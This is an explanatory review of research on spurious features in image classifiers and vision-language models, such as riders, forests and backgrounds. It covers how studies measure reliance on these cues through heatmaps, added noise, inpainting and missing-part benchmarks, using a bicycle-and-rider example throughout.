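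A unit that responds to riders may not have much to do with riding either. In the Salient ImageNet record for "swimming trunks", all five workers judged that unit 1308 responds to an object other than the trunks, and four of them described it as a person or a body. The same unit is among the top five for "tub", where the workers for Salient ImageNet's *feature 1308* mostly described people in the tub. It seems to be a general detector of people, or of bare skin, that the network uses for both labels. Units 1274 and 191 could be similar. For the snowmobile, another ridden vehicle, only one worker saw a human in Salient ImageNet's *feature 1620*, and the other four saw snow or ice.

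### What five workers can establish

Some of the workers' answers are careless. The fifth worker on the "bikini" unit chose "background" and explained, "It was really good and different." Three of the five workers who judged Salient ImageNet's feature 1781 for "sandal" chose "separate object", because the focus was on feet. One of those three wrote that feet are not part of an oxygen mask, which looks like text left over from another task. The other two workers chose "main object", so if this worker had agreed with them, the feature would have counted as core. The vote on the tandem's unit 1274 was unanimous, which makes it much more reliable.

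Even careful workers can judge only where the bright region lies. The evidence that the network uses the region comes from the unit's weight and average value. A high average contribution does not establish whether the network's answer would change without that contribution.

The workers' heatmaps were also as coarse as Grad-CAM maps, too coarse to separate a cyclist's legs from the bicycle frame. The strengthened photographs can help, as they did for the cougar and the wires, but only if they clearly show more of the legs or more of the frame. The "core" label is therefore less reliable for cues that overlap the object than for water or sky.

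### Adding noise to the cue

Singla and Feizi next tested whether an ordinary ResNet-50, trained without the adversarial alterations, depended on the same regions. For each pair they took the 65 training photographs with the strongest response and added random noise where the heatmap was bright:

altered photograph = x + σ(z × m)

In this formula, x is the original image, z is random noise, m is the heatmap on a scale from 0 to 1, and σ sets the strength of the noise, here 0.25. The researchers preferred noise to black patches because the content stays visible and because the network had never trained on photographs with blacked-out regions.

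| Label | Spurious region | Fall in accuracy | Net loss out of 65 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space bar | Other keys | 46.2 points | 30 |
| Band aid | Fingers | 41.5 points | 27 |
| Plate | Food | 32.3 points | 21 |
| Butterfly | Flowers | 21.5 points | 14 |
| Potter's wheel | Vase | 21.5 points | 14 |

The network correctly classified 95.4% of the unaltered photographs of a "drake", a male duck. Adding noise to either of two spurious regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by more than 41 percentage points, whereas adding noise to any of three core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by less than 5. Averaged over all the labels, however, noise on spurious regions lowered accuracy about as much as noise on core regions in each of four standard networks.

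Singla and colleagues later identified flaws in that comparison. The two averages came from different photographs and labels, the spurious heatmaps were less reliable, and the core and spurious regions could overlap. Overlap is a particular problem for cues that touch the object. Noise added to the fingers can easily cover part of the band aid, and noise added to a tandem's riders would cover part of the tandem.

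In the revised test, they widened the core region and put the noise either everywhere outside it or everywhere inside it, using the same photographs for both. "Core accuracy" (C) is the accuracy with noise outside the region, when only the object is clean, and "spurious accuracy" (S) is the accuracy with noise inside. Some networks cope well with noise anywhere, so the researchers divided the gap between the two by the largest gap possible for a network with the same average, ā:

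relative core sensitivity = (C − S) / (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā))

A network with a core accuracy of 60% and a spurious accuracy of 30% averages 45%. The largest possible gap between two accuracies with that average is 90 points, so the network's 30-point gap gives it a score of 30/90, or 0.33. A score of 0 means that noise lowers accuracy equally inside and outside.

Across 42 networks, convolutional designs averaged 0.41 and transformers 0.23. Transformer versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, scored lowest. The convolutional average is well above zero, so the design of the first test probably contributed to the earlier finding of no difference. Accuracy on unaltered photographs does not predict core accuracy well. EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4 were within 0.4 points of each other on the former but 9.2 points apart on the latter.

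The revised test handles a rider's legs worse than the original does. It widens the core region by 30 pixels in every direction, on photographs that are typically 224 pixels square, so legs beside a bicycle frame would nearly always fall inside the region and be counted as part of the bicycle.

### Forest without a mountain bike

*Spurious Features Everywhere* raises a different objection, that single units are a poor guide to what a network has learned. With 2,048 units for 1,000 labels, many units have to be shared by several labels, and the top five for one label often respond to largely the same photographs. None of the top five for "hummingbird" picked out the bird feeder, although 15% of the hummingbird training photographs show a feeder and another 15% show part of one.

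A cue like this is easy to miss when units are ranked by their average contribution. Suppose one unit adds 10 points in 15% of the photographs and nothing in the rest, while another adds 2 points in every photograph. The first ranks lower because it averages 1.5 points, but its contribution varies far more from photograph to photograph.

The alternative in the paper is neural PCA, which looks for that variation. PCA, or principal component analysis, is a standard way of finding the directions in which data vary most. The method works as follows:

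1. For every training photograph with a given label, list the contribution of each unit to the label's score, wⱼrⱼ.
2. Find the combinations of units whose contributions vary most across these photographs. These are the components, and the score is exactly the sum of their contributions αₗ and a constant.
3. For each of the first 128 components, start from a plain grey image and alter it to make αₗ as large as possible.
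4. Keep the ten components whose generated images the network assigns to the label with the most confidence.
5. Have a person compare each generated image with five training photographs and their heatmaps.

If the image generated for "hummingbird" shows a feeder and no bird, and the network still confidently labels it a hummingbird, the feeder alone is probably enough to produce that label. One researcher went through all 1,000 labels in about 13 hours, and a second checked the results. They agreed on 322 spurious components in 230 labels, fewer than the 630 in Salient ImageNet because the criteria were stricter.

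The first neural PCA component for "mountain bike" was spurious. Its generated image shows forest, and its heatmaps highlight the forest in the training photographs. Neural PCA may be less suited to finding a cue that is nearly always present. If almost every tandem in the training photographs had riders on it, the riders' contribution would vary little, and an average would be a better way to find it.

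The researchers then looked for real photographs that contained the cue but not the object. They ranked the 9 million pictures in Open Images by αₗ and kept a picture if at least two of four classifiers gave it the wrong label and two people agreed that the object was absent. The resulting collection, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 photographs for each of 100 labels, including "mountain bike". None of the photographs were masked or blurred, so such editing cannot have caused the errors. The classifiers labelled some photographs of bees on a feeder "hummingbird", even though "bee" is also an ImageNet label.

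The researchers scored each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it gives the label a higher score on a randomly chosen test photograph of the object than on a randomly chosen photograph of the cue alone. A perfect classifier scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. The adversarially trained network used to find the cues averaged 0.63 over the 100 labels. For "band aid" it scored only 0.25, so in about three of every four comparisons it gave the higher "band aid" score to the picture without a band aid.

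The researchers selected pictures that had already fooled classifiers, so these scores do not measure how often a forest leads to the answer "mountain bike". They also ran a small test without that selection, on ten pictures each of bird feeders, canals with buildings, and American flags. The same network labelled six of the feeders "hummingbird", eight of the canal scenes "gondola" and seven of the flags "flagpole". When the researchers removed the spurious components' positive contributions from the scores, these errors fell to three, four and none. This shows that the components caused many of the errors, which a heatmap could not have established.

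A similar test for legs would need pictures of people in a cycling posture with no bicycle, perhaps in pedal boats.

### Eighty-nine classifiers, mostly one training set

In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2022) used the 630 spurious pairs to sort photographs. For each photograph, they measured how many standard deviations each of the label's spurious units was above or below its average for that label, then averaged the results into a score they call spuriosity. Photographs of otters in water score high, while those of otters on land score low. For tandems, units 1274 and 191 should rank photographs with prominent riders near the top and those of parked tandems near the bottom.

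The spurious gap is a classifier's accuracy on the ten highest-ranked validation photographs of a label minus its accuracy on the ten lowest-ranked. Over the 357 labels with a known spurious cue, all 89 classifiers did worse when the cues were absent, by 10 to 30 points. The variance in the gaps was 3.1 times as large between labels as between classifiers. Classifiers tended to have large gaps on the same labels, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of classifiers. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that a classifier's bias depends far more on its training data than on the training method.

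The gap was negative for 15.7% of the labels. On photographs of car wheels, the classifiers were 54.2 points less accurate when the spurious cue, the body of the car, was prominent, presumably because they often gave the car's label instead. In the study, 63.8% of the spurious features were core features of some other label.

The conclusion about training data is plausible, but the experiment supports it only indirectly. All the classifiers except the CLIP models had trained on ImageNet, so the comparison hardly varied the training data. The factor of 3.1 may also be too high. Each label's gap is calculated from the same 20 photographs for every classifier, so an unusually hard photograph affects all 89 results, and averaging over classifiers does not remove the effect. A classifier's overall gap is averaged over thousands of photographs, so one hard photograph barely changes it. The shared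 photographs could also account for part of the correlation.

*Spurious Features Everywhere* tests networks of the same design with different training data. Some had trained only on ImageNet, and others had first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,000 labels. The table gives their average AUC on Spurious ImageNet.

| Design | ImageNet only | ImageNet-21k first |
|---|---|---|
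| EfficientNetV2-L | 0.851 | 0.893 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 |

More varied data helped all three, though "flagpole" and "bookshop" remained difficult. It probably helped partly because ImageNet-21k has separate labels for some of the cues, such as flags and bird feeders, so a network has to learn to distinguish them from the objects they accompany. A label for riders might help with bicycles in the same way, but the PASCAL network had a "person" label and still used people on board as evidence for a boat.

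## Photographs with the object kept and its usual company removed

The most direct way to find out whether a classifier needs the rider is to remove the rider from the photograph and run the classifier again. A saliency map estimates a region's influence from the unedited photograph, whereas editing the region shows how the score actually changes. An editor can also cut along the edge of a leg, while a Grad-CAM cell usually covers both leg and frame.

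Saliency maps and object-removal tests can disagree. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) shows a photograph of a tennis player with an input-gradient map from which a reader could easily conclude that the classifier was ignoring the player. Yet removing the player stopped the classifier from predicting a racket, while removing the racket and keeping the player did not.

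### Four versions of one photograph

A full test needs four versions of the photograph, showing the bicycle and rider together, the bicycle alone, the rider alone, and neither. The scores below are invented and use a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Rider | No rider |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| No bicycle | 0.70 | 0.05 |

The rider adds 0.35 to the "bicycle" score when the bicycle is present (0.95 − 0.60) and 0.65 when it is absent (0.70 − 0.05). The bicycle adds 0.25 when the rider is present and 0.55 when the rider is absent. On average, the rider adds 0.50 and the bicycle 0.40, so this classifier relies slightly more on the rider. The two averages add up to the full 0.90 difference between the photograph with both and the photograph with neither.

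Each cue adds less to the score when the other is present, partly because the score cannot go above 1, a limit that odds don't have. The bicycle alone raises the odds from 1:19 to 3:2, a factor of 28.5, and the rider alone raises them to 7:3, a factor of about 44. If the two cues were independent evidence, the full photograph would have odds of about 66:1, a score of 0.985. Its actual score is 0.95, or odds of only 19:1, so the two cues overlap.

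If the classifier labels a photograph "bicycle" whenever the score is above 0.5, it gets only the rider without a bicycle wrong and the other three versions right. A test set of ridden and parked bicycles would therefore show no errors, even though the rider alone is enough to get the label. Photographs without the object need separate treatment, and the studies below mostly compare the two cells in the top row.

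### Rackets without players

Plumb and colleagues ran this comparison on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which annotators outlined every object of 80 kinds. They covered one kind of object with grey boxes and counted how often a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, changed its answer about another kind. Covering the people changed its answer about tennis rackets 63% of the time. On unedited photographs, the network found 86.6% of the rackets when people were present and 41.2% when no one was. About 99% of the training photographs with a racket also had a person in them.

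About 2,700 pairs of objects had at least 25 training photographs each. In 29 of these pairs, covering the companion changed the network's answer at least 40% of the time. The grey boxes could have caused some of these changes by themselves, since the network had never seen any in training. But across all the pairs, covering an object changed the answer only 10% of the time on average, so the boxes probably don't explain the results for the 29 pairs.

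Some of the 29 pairs are predictable, such as forks and dining tables, or frisbees and dogs. Others are less obvious. A cat counted as evidence against a tie, and people mattered for toothbrushes even though they were no more common in photographs with a toothbrush than in the collection as a whole (54% in both). Conversely, Plumb and colleagues built training sets in which they controlled how often two objects appeared together, and for 5 of 13 pairs, even a very strong correlation reduced the networks' accuracy on balanced test data little or not at all. Knowing how often bicycles have riders is therefore not enough to predict whether a network will use the rider.

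### When the keyboard is missing and the score goes up

Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, had earlier proposed a condition that a classifier robust to changes of context should meet. They also worked on COCO, but used inpainting instead of grey boxes. A program cut out an object along its outline, and a second neural network filled the hole with plausible background. They removed one object at a time, and only objects that covered less than 30% of the picture, because the filling looked poor in larger holes.

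Take a photograph that contains an object, such as a keyboard, and several companions. The "keyboard" score S should satisfy

S(photograph without one companion) ≥ S(photograph without the keyboard)

for every companion. The picture on the left still contains a keyboard and the one on the right does not, so a higher score on the right means that the classifier has ranked the two the wrong way round. Shetty and colleagues counted violations in two ways:

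- The strict measure is the share of photographs in which the lowest score on the left, over all the companions, is below the score on the right.
- The softer measure is the share in which the average score on the left is below the score on the right.

The invented bicycle scores violate the condition because the bicycle without its rider scores 0.60, while the rider without the bicycle scores 0.70. The strict and softer measures give the same result here because the bicycle has only one companion. Suppose the photograph also contains a handbag, and removing only the handbag leaves a score of 0.94. The strict measure still counts a violation because it uses the lowest score with the bicycle kept, 0.60, but the softer measure doesn't because it uses the average, which is now 0.77. A classifier has more chances to fail the strict test on a crowded photograph, so some of the difference between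 kinds of object may come from how crowded their photographs are.

The classifier was a VGG-19, a now-obsolete convolutional network, with a few layers added. It violated the strict condition in 34% of cases and the softer one in 24%. In one example, its "keyboard" score for a desk was 4.67 with the keyboard removed and only 1.99 with the monitors removed. The computer mouse was the worst case, with strict violations in more than 90% of photographs despite a high average precision of 0.88. Keyboards, sinks and tennis rackets also had good precision but violations in more than half of photographs. Zebras, elephants and giraffes had high precision and few violations.

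Shetty and colleagues suggest that a classifier relies on an object's usual companion when the object is small or hard to detect and the companion is easy to detect. Computer mice sit next to monitors, and more than 90% of the photographs with a skateboard, surfboard or tennis racket include a person. A bicycle is larger than a mouse, but much of it is thin tubing and spokes, so the explanation could also apply to bicycles. They plot results for each kind of object but give no number for bicycles in the paper or its supplement.

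They then tried to repair the classifier by training it on edited photographs. In one version, they removed an object at random from training photographs and dropped its label. In the other, they also added a penalty to the loss whenever the condition failed:

penalty = max(0, S(without the object) − lowest S(without one companion))

For the invented bicycle scores, the penalty is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10. It falls to zero once the bicycle without its rider scores at least as high as the rider without the bicycle.

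The three middle columns of the results table show average precision, averaged over the kinds of object. UnRel is a separate collection of unedited photographs of objects in unusual situations.

| Training | All COCO test photographs | Photographs of a single object | UnRel | Strict violations | Softer violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 34% | 24% |
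| Random removals added | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 32% | 22% |
| Removals and penalty | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 25% | 14% |

The penalty cut violations from 95% to under 36% for mice and from 58% to 28% for keyboards, without lowering ordinary precision. Random removals without the penalty hardly reduced violations, but did slightly better on UnRel and on single objects. The penalty trained the network on the same quantity that the violation measures count, using pictures from the same inpainting program, so some of the improvement may be specific to such pictures. The gains on unedited photographs are smaller, but they are better evidence that the network depends less on context.

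The paper's title comes from a second experiment, which used a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. Removing a car noticeably changed how accurately the network outlined the road in 21% of cases and the sidewalk in 22%. The network also outlined sidewalks less accurately in unedited photographs without cars, where the overlap between the sidewalk it marked and the true one was 0.40, compared with 0.67 in photographs with cars.

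### Noise inside and outside the outline

Researchers can also weaken a region without removing it. To do this, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues built RIVAL10, a collection of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, including birds, cars, dogs and ships, with the object outlined in each (*A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds, Backgrounds*, 2022). They added random noise either to the object or to everything else, at seven strengths, and repeated each trial ten times. With about 5,000 test photographs, that came to 350,000 trials for each type of model.

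Their measure, relative foreground sensitivity, has the same formula as the relative core sensitivity described earlier, with the object's outline in place of the core region. It runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that noise on the background lowers accuracy more than noise on the object.

Every model classified at least 90% of the clean photographs correctly, so ordinary accuracy hardly distinguished them. Their sensitivities differed widely:

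- ResNets with adversarial training had the lowest relative foreground sensitivity, far below ordinary ResNets.
- Models trained by contrastive methods, which learn by comparing pictures with other pictures or with captions, also scored low.
- Transformers depended more on the object as the noise grew stronger, while ResNets stayed about the same.

Salient ImageNet and *Spurious Features Everywhere* both used adversarially trained networks to audit ImageNet features. Given the finding about adversarial training, such networks may depend more on riders and forests than ordinary ones do, so the cues found in these audits are best treated as candidates to test on other networks.

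Sensitivity to noise also varied with the kind of object. For ships and birds, the networks were often more sensitive to noise in the background than to noise on the object. Moayeri and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps with the objects' outlines and found about the same overlap for every type of model, so the maps did not reflect the large differences between networks that the noise had revealed.

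### Hard ImageNet

In Salient ImageNet, all five of the most important features were spurious for 15 labels. *Hard ImageNet* (Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, 2022) made these labels into a separate benchmark, with 19,097 training photographs, 750 validation photographs and hand-drawn outlines of the objects. The labels include "ski", "seat belt", "snorkel", "hockey puck", "balance beam" and "miniskirt". Many are things that people wear, hold or stand on, so they resemble a ridden bicycle more than most ImageNet objects do.

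The researchers tested a ResNet-50 and a small transformer called DeiT, after retraining only the last layer of each on the 15 labels.

| Test | ResNet-50 | DeiT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, unedited photographs | 94.3% | 96.8% |
| Share still given the label with the object greyed out | 75.9% | 84.2% |
| The same with a grey box over the object | 69.4% | 80.5% |
| Relative foreground sensitivity, moderate noise | −0.18 | −0.19 |
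| Relative foreground sensitivity, strong noise | −0.27 | −0.35 |

Random guessing among 15 labels would be right about 7% of the time, so the surroundings alone were usually enough to identify the label. One of the published heatmaps is brightest on a person's legs, presumably for the label "miniskirt".

The objects in these photographs are smaller and further from the centre than those in RIVAL10. Developers usually crop a photograph to its central square before classifying it, which removes the object from some Hard ImageNet photographs. The objects' small size also affects the noise test, because equal noise on every pixel puts far more total noise on a large background than on a hockey puck, and this lowers the measure. When Moayeri and colleagues kept the total amount of noise equal instead, the retrained networks scored about the same on Hard ImageNet as on RIVAL10 at low noise levels.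 At higher levels, and for networks used without retraining, scores on Hard ImageNet were still clearly lower.

### New backgrounds and cows on beaches

A tester can also replace the surroundings instead of removing them. ImageNet-9, which Moayeri and colleagues cite as a forerunner of their own tests, swaps backgrounds between photographs of different classes. If accuracy falls even though the object is unchanged, the classifier was using the background. Plumb and colleagues point out that such a test doesn't identify which thing in the background the network relies on. In a photograph of a cyclist, for example, a swap that kept only the bicycle would remove the rider, the road and the traffic at once.

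Wang and Lu give recent figures for two collections of composite pictures, Waterbirds and UrbanCars. UrbanCars has two spurious cues, the background and an object beside the car. Each figure is an average across two models, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 (a common transformer), both trained in the ordinary way.

| | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the cues fit the label | 98.1% | 98.3% |
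| Accuracy on the worst combination | 75.8% | 47.7% |
| Worst combination, after removing the cue | 85.7% | 63.8% |
| Cues fit the label, after removing the cue | 93.0% | 90.7% |

Removing the cue from the test pictures helped where the cue had been misleading and hurt where it had been useful. Erasing riders before classification would probably have a similar effect, improving results on some unusual photographs and worsening them on ordinary photographs of people cycling.

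A classifier can miss a cow on a beach because nearly all the cows in its training photographs stood on grass. This is the standard example of the failure outside the laboratory. *SpurLens* reports a measured case in Llama-3.2, a vision-language model, which recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes but 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse.

### Newer models and a snowboarder's trousers

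The drops persist in newer models, at least in small ones. For each kind of object, *SpurLens* uses GPT-4 to propose up to 32 items that often appear with it. An object detector then ranks unedited photographs by how clearly each item appears, and the researchers compare a model's accuracy at the two ends of the ranking. When the most influential item was absent, average accuracy across the objects in COCO fell from 96.9% to 86.4% for a nine-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 from 2026, and from 88.0% to 67.6% for GPT-4o-mini. Newer models are not consistently better, since on a selection of 100 ImageNet labels Qwen3.5 lost 13.8 points and its predecessor, Qwen2-VL, lost only 6.7. Adding a warning about the misleading item to the prompt did not reliably help.

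The averages somewhat overstate the gap for a typical cue, because the researchers report the largest gap among many candidates for each object. A comparison with random rankings suggests that the gaps are not due to chance. None of the five models in the study is among the largest of 2026, so it is unclear how far the strongest current models share the weakness.

The snowboard result is similar to the example of the rider's legs. Trousers were the most influential item for four of the five models, with gaps of 18.4 to 23.8 points. Qwen3.5's gap was 20.5 points. For mountain bikes, the most influential item was a backpack for three of the models, and Qwen3.5's gap was 13.3 points. Both results suggest that the models recognise the equipment more easily when someone is using it.

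Snowboards may simply be easier to recognise in the photographs where trousers are visible. The object detector finds trousers most confidently in close-ups, where the snowboard is also large. Photographs without visible trousers may show distant riders or boards half hidden in a rack, which anyone would find harder to recognise. Comparing a photograph with an edited copy of itself avoids these differences, which remain when different unedited photographs are compared. The evidence for tennis rackets is stronger because both methods lead to the same conclusion.

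### What removing a rider does to the bicycle

Inpainting leaves traces, such as smeared texture or a faint outline, and a network may respond to those. Shetty and colleagues checked for this in the street scenes. They left the car in the picture, flipped its outline from left to right across the image, and inpainted the area it then covered. In the published example, the network's output hardly changed. They did not report this check for the classifier.

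A flipped outline would not be an adequate check for a cyclist, because the rider overlaps the bicycle and the flipped area may not. Unlike a parked car behind the bicycle, a leg in front of it hides part of the frame, so removing the leg leaves a gap in the bicycle that the inpainting network has to fill. If the network fills the gap with street, the bicycle's score may fall because a tube now looks broken. If it draws a plausible tube instead, the edited image contains evidence of a bicycle that was not visible in the original. In the four-cell example, the fall from 0.95 to 0.60 could therefore overstate or understate the rider's contribution.

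The exact edge of the cut also matters. Shetty and colleagues widened each outline slightly to avoid leaving a rim of the old object. Around a cyclist's leg, a margin of a few pixels could erase a frame tube that is only about four pixels wide. Plumb and colleagues kept the main object out of the area they covered. That protects the frame, but the shape of the grey area can still show where a leg crossed the tubes. The 30% limit on size would also exclude many close-ups, where the rider fills much of the picture.

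One useful control would be to cover the rider's legs with something that hides exactly the same parts of the bicycle but does not look like legs, such as a patch of hedge. The same parts of the bicycle would then be visible in both pictures, so a fall in the score would be due to the loss of the legs or the oddness of the patch. Putting a similar patch elsewhere in the picture could help to measure the effect of the oddness. A better control would be to photograph a bicycle on a stand from a fixed camera, with and without a rider. That would need no inpainting, although the rider would still hide part of the bicycle's frame in one of the pictures.

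## Photographs with the object or a part removed and the rest kept

Removing the rider from a photograph tests whether a model depends on the rider to recognise the bicycle. If the bicycle is removed instead, the photograph tests whether the rider is enough for the model to predict "bicycle" when there isn't one. In the four-cell test, the photograph with the rider but no bicycle scored 0.70. Web images that contain only a spurious feature test the same thing without any editing. Researchers have also removed single parts, such as a wheel, and in one study nearly all of the picture.

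### Where the missing wheel would be

*Hallucination in Object Detection* (Kayhan, Vredebregt and van Gemert, 2021) introduces DelftBikes, a collection of 10,000 photographs, each showing one bicycle. Annotators drew a box around each of 22 parts, such as the front wheel, saddle and bell, and recorded its state. About 60.5% of the parts were intact, 6% damaged, 19.5% absent and 14% occluded, meaning partly or fully hidden. For an absent part, the annotators drew the box where the part would most likely have been, which Kayhan and colleagues admit was partly guesswork.

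They then trained three object detectors, programs that draw a box around each thing they find and name it. They trained the detectors on 8,000 of the photographs, using only the parts that were present, and tested them on the other 2,000. To check whether a detector put a missing part in its usual place, the researchers divided the area shared by the detector's box and the annotators' box by the total area the two boxes covered. This overlap is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that share no area. For comparison, they trained a ResNet-50 classifier that lists the parts in a photograph without locating them.

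| System | Present parts reported | Missing parts reported anywhere | Missing parts reported, overlap of at least 0.1 | Missing parts reported, overlap of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 92% | 32% | 28% | 14% |
| RetinaNet | 99% | 79% | 62% | about 20% |
| YOLOv3 | 95% | 77% | 64% | about 20% |
| ResNet-50 classifier | 91% | 32% | – | – |

All of these systems are now old. Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet had similar average precision, the usual score for detectors, because false reports made with low confidence barely affect it. Kayhan and colleagues therefore proposed a different score. With P for the share of present parts that a detector reports and M for the share of missing ones, it is

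F = (1 + β²) · P(1 − M) / (β²(1 − M) + P)

They set β to 0.1 to penalise false reports much more than missed parts. At this value, the score is almost exactly 1 − M, so it hardly depends on how many of the parts present a detector finds. Faster R-CNN scored 0.72, RetinaNet 0.38 and YOLOv3 0.36.

The false reports are probably less common than the table suggests. Kayhan and colleagues counted occluded parts as missing, and these make up about two-fifths of the "missing" parts. Some of them were partly visible, so a detector that reported them was not necessarily wrong. The paper also doesn't state how confident a detector had to be for a detection to count. A low threshold would increase reports of both kinds of parts, and RetinaNet reported the most of both, so some of the difference between detectors may come from this setting.

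The photographs mostly show bicycles from the side, in similar positions. When the researchers drew the average box for each part, the boxes together looked like a bicycle. A detector could therefore locate a missing wheel from the position of the fork or from where wheels usually appear in the picture. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, but shifting or flipping the test photographs might.

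### Fifty pixels out of a thousand

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, removed almost everything from the picture and kept only the pixels that a particular network needed most. They worked mainly on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, 32 pixels square, with ten labels. Their method selects the pixels as follows:

1. Record the network's probability for the label it gives the whole picture.
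2. Mask each remaining pixel in turn, by replacing it with the average value over all images, and find the pixel whose loss lowers the probability least.
3. Mask that pixel for good, and repeat until none are left.
4. Restore the last 5% of pixels to be masked, about 51 of the 1,024, and leave the rest of the picture blank.

Masking one pixel at a time would take far too long on ImageNet photographs, so the researchers ranked the pixels by gradient and masked many at once.

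The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. The first three columns of figures are for networks trained on whole images. The last two are for new networks trained and tested on images with 95% of the pixels blank.

| Network | Whole images | Selected 5% | Random 5% | Trained on selected 5% | Trained on random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
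| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

Four people classified 100 images reduced to the selected 5% of their pixels and got 19.2% right on average, where guessing would get 10%. People get about 94% of the whole images right. On ImageNet, an Inception network trained on a selected 10% of the pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with about 77.5% for one trained on whole photographs. The pixels that were enough for a confident answer often lay outside the object. For a pizza, they were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table, and for a giant panda, they included bamboo.

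Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for when a network finds strong evidence for a label in pixels that mean nothing to a person. They conclude that the patterns are real regularities in the data, because new networks could learn from the selected pixels. That is plausible, but the first network's answer determined which pixels were kept, so their arrangement could reveal the label. Networks trained on random pixels do not rule this out, because a random arrangement carries no such information. The subsets also depended heavily on the network. One ResNet18 classified its own subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained in the same way from a different random start, got only 25.8% of them right.

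The method finds pixels that are sufficient for an answer, but many other subsets of the same photograph might be sufficient too. A network that can identify a bicycle from 50 scattered pixels may still use the wheels when they are visible. The result still complicates the idea of a pseudo-shape cue, because a heatmap could be bright on a cyclist's legs due to a few pixels that together look nothing like a leg. Saying that the classifier uses the legs would then be misleading about the cue, even though the location is right.

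### Two reasons for reporting a missing handlebar

A model could report a handlebar that isn't there because of a context cue in the photograph, such as a rider's outstretched arms, or because it has learned from other photographs or from text to expect handlebars on bicycles. Such expectations matter more for vision-language models than for classifiers, because vision-language models have also learned from a great deal of writing about what objects are like.

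Some invented numbers show how the expectation and the context cue combine. Suppose one bicycle in 100 lacks a handlebar, so the expectation alone gives odds of 99 to 1 that a given bicycle has one. In this photograph, the place where the handlebar should be looks empty, which is 20 times as likely if it is missing as if it is there but hard to make out. That lowers the odds to 99 to 20, or about 5 to 1. If a rider's arms are four times as likely to be outstretched on a complete bicycle as on one without a handlebar, this context cue raises the odds to about 20 to 1, so a handlebar is still likely even though none is visible.

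An experiment can separate the two causes by changing only one of them. Erasing the rider removes the context cue, but the expectation remains as long as the model still recognises a bicycle. Testing the model on an object it has never encountered removes the expectation but keeps the context.

### A bicycle without its handlebar

The best current evidence on missing parts comes from Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MissingBench-Verified*. They took 175 real photographs of ordinary objects and removed one essential part at a time, such as a bicycle's handlebar or a kettle's spout, which gave 452 pairs of original and edited photographs. They used an AI image editor for 64% of the edited copies and a manual eraser for the rest. Nine vision-language models released in 2026 had to choose whether the named part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible.

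| | Missing part noticed | Correct on the originals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70.1% | 97.1% |
| Qwen3.8 Omni Flash | 60.4% | 96.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 54.2% | 98.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.0% | 94.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.9% | 99.8% |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 46.2% | 97.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 45.1% | 96.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 42.7% | 99.1% |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 39.6% | 96.2% |
| Three people | 97.6% | 100% |

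The human figure somewhat overstates how well people did, because the researchers re-edited 21 photographs that had failed a check based on the same people's answers. Even so, the gap between people and models is very large. All nine models failed to detect the absence in 73 of the photographs, and all nine detected it in 72. When the models were wrong, they answered "clearly visible" more often than "hard to see".

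The wording of the question does not explain the errors. In a separate test, five of the models were asked to list every visible part, without being told which part mattered. They still listed the removed part in 20% to 49% of the edited photographs, and they ranked in the same order as before.

Luo and colleagues also gave each model a simulated report from an object detector, which correctly stated that the part had not been found. When the models received the report after their first answer, with a request to reconsider, they noticed an average of 66.1% of missing parts, up from 50.6%. Depending on the model, 44% to 85% of the initial errors remained. Some of the improvement may be due to the request to reconsider.

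Each edited photograph keeps the rest of the object and the whole scene, so the benchmark cannot separate the effects of context and expectation. It covers 387 parts with at most seven photographs for each, which is too few for a separate result on handlebars.

### Dogs with five legs

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, came closer to separating the two causes. They changed one element of familiar things, such as by adding a fifth leg to a dog or a fourth stripe to an Adidas logo, and asked five models of the time to count. The models were right every time on unaltered pictures but averaged 17.1% on altered ones, where 75.7% of their answers matched the usual number. They counted the legs correctly for only 2.1% of the animals, a task people do almost perfectly after a two-second look. Moondream-2B, a small model trained to count, scored 74.4%.

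Three of their experiments bear on the cause:

- **Less context.** Removing the background raised average accuracy to 38.1% and cut the share of usual answers to 35.1%.
- **More expectation.** Writing the name of the subject, such as "Adidas", above the picture lowered accuracy to 12.6%.
- **Context without expectation.** The researchers drew new grids in which the number of shapes per cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. The models counted that cell correctly 22.4% of the time, and 56% of their wrong answers fitted the pattern of the surrounding cells.

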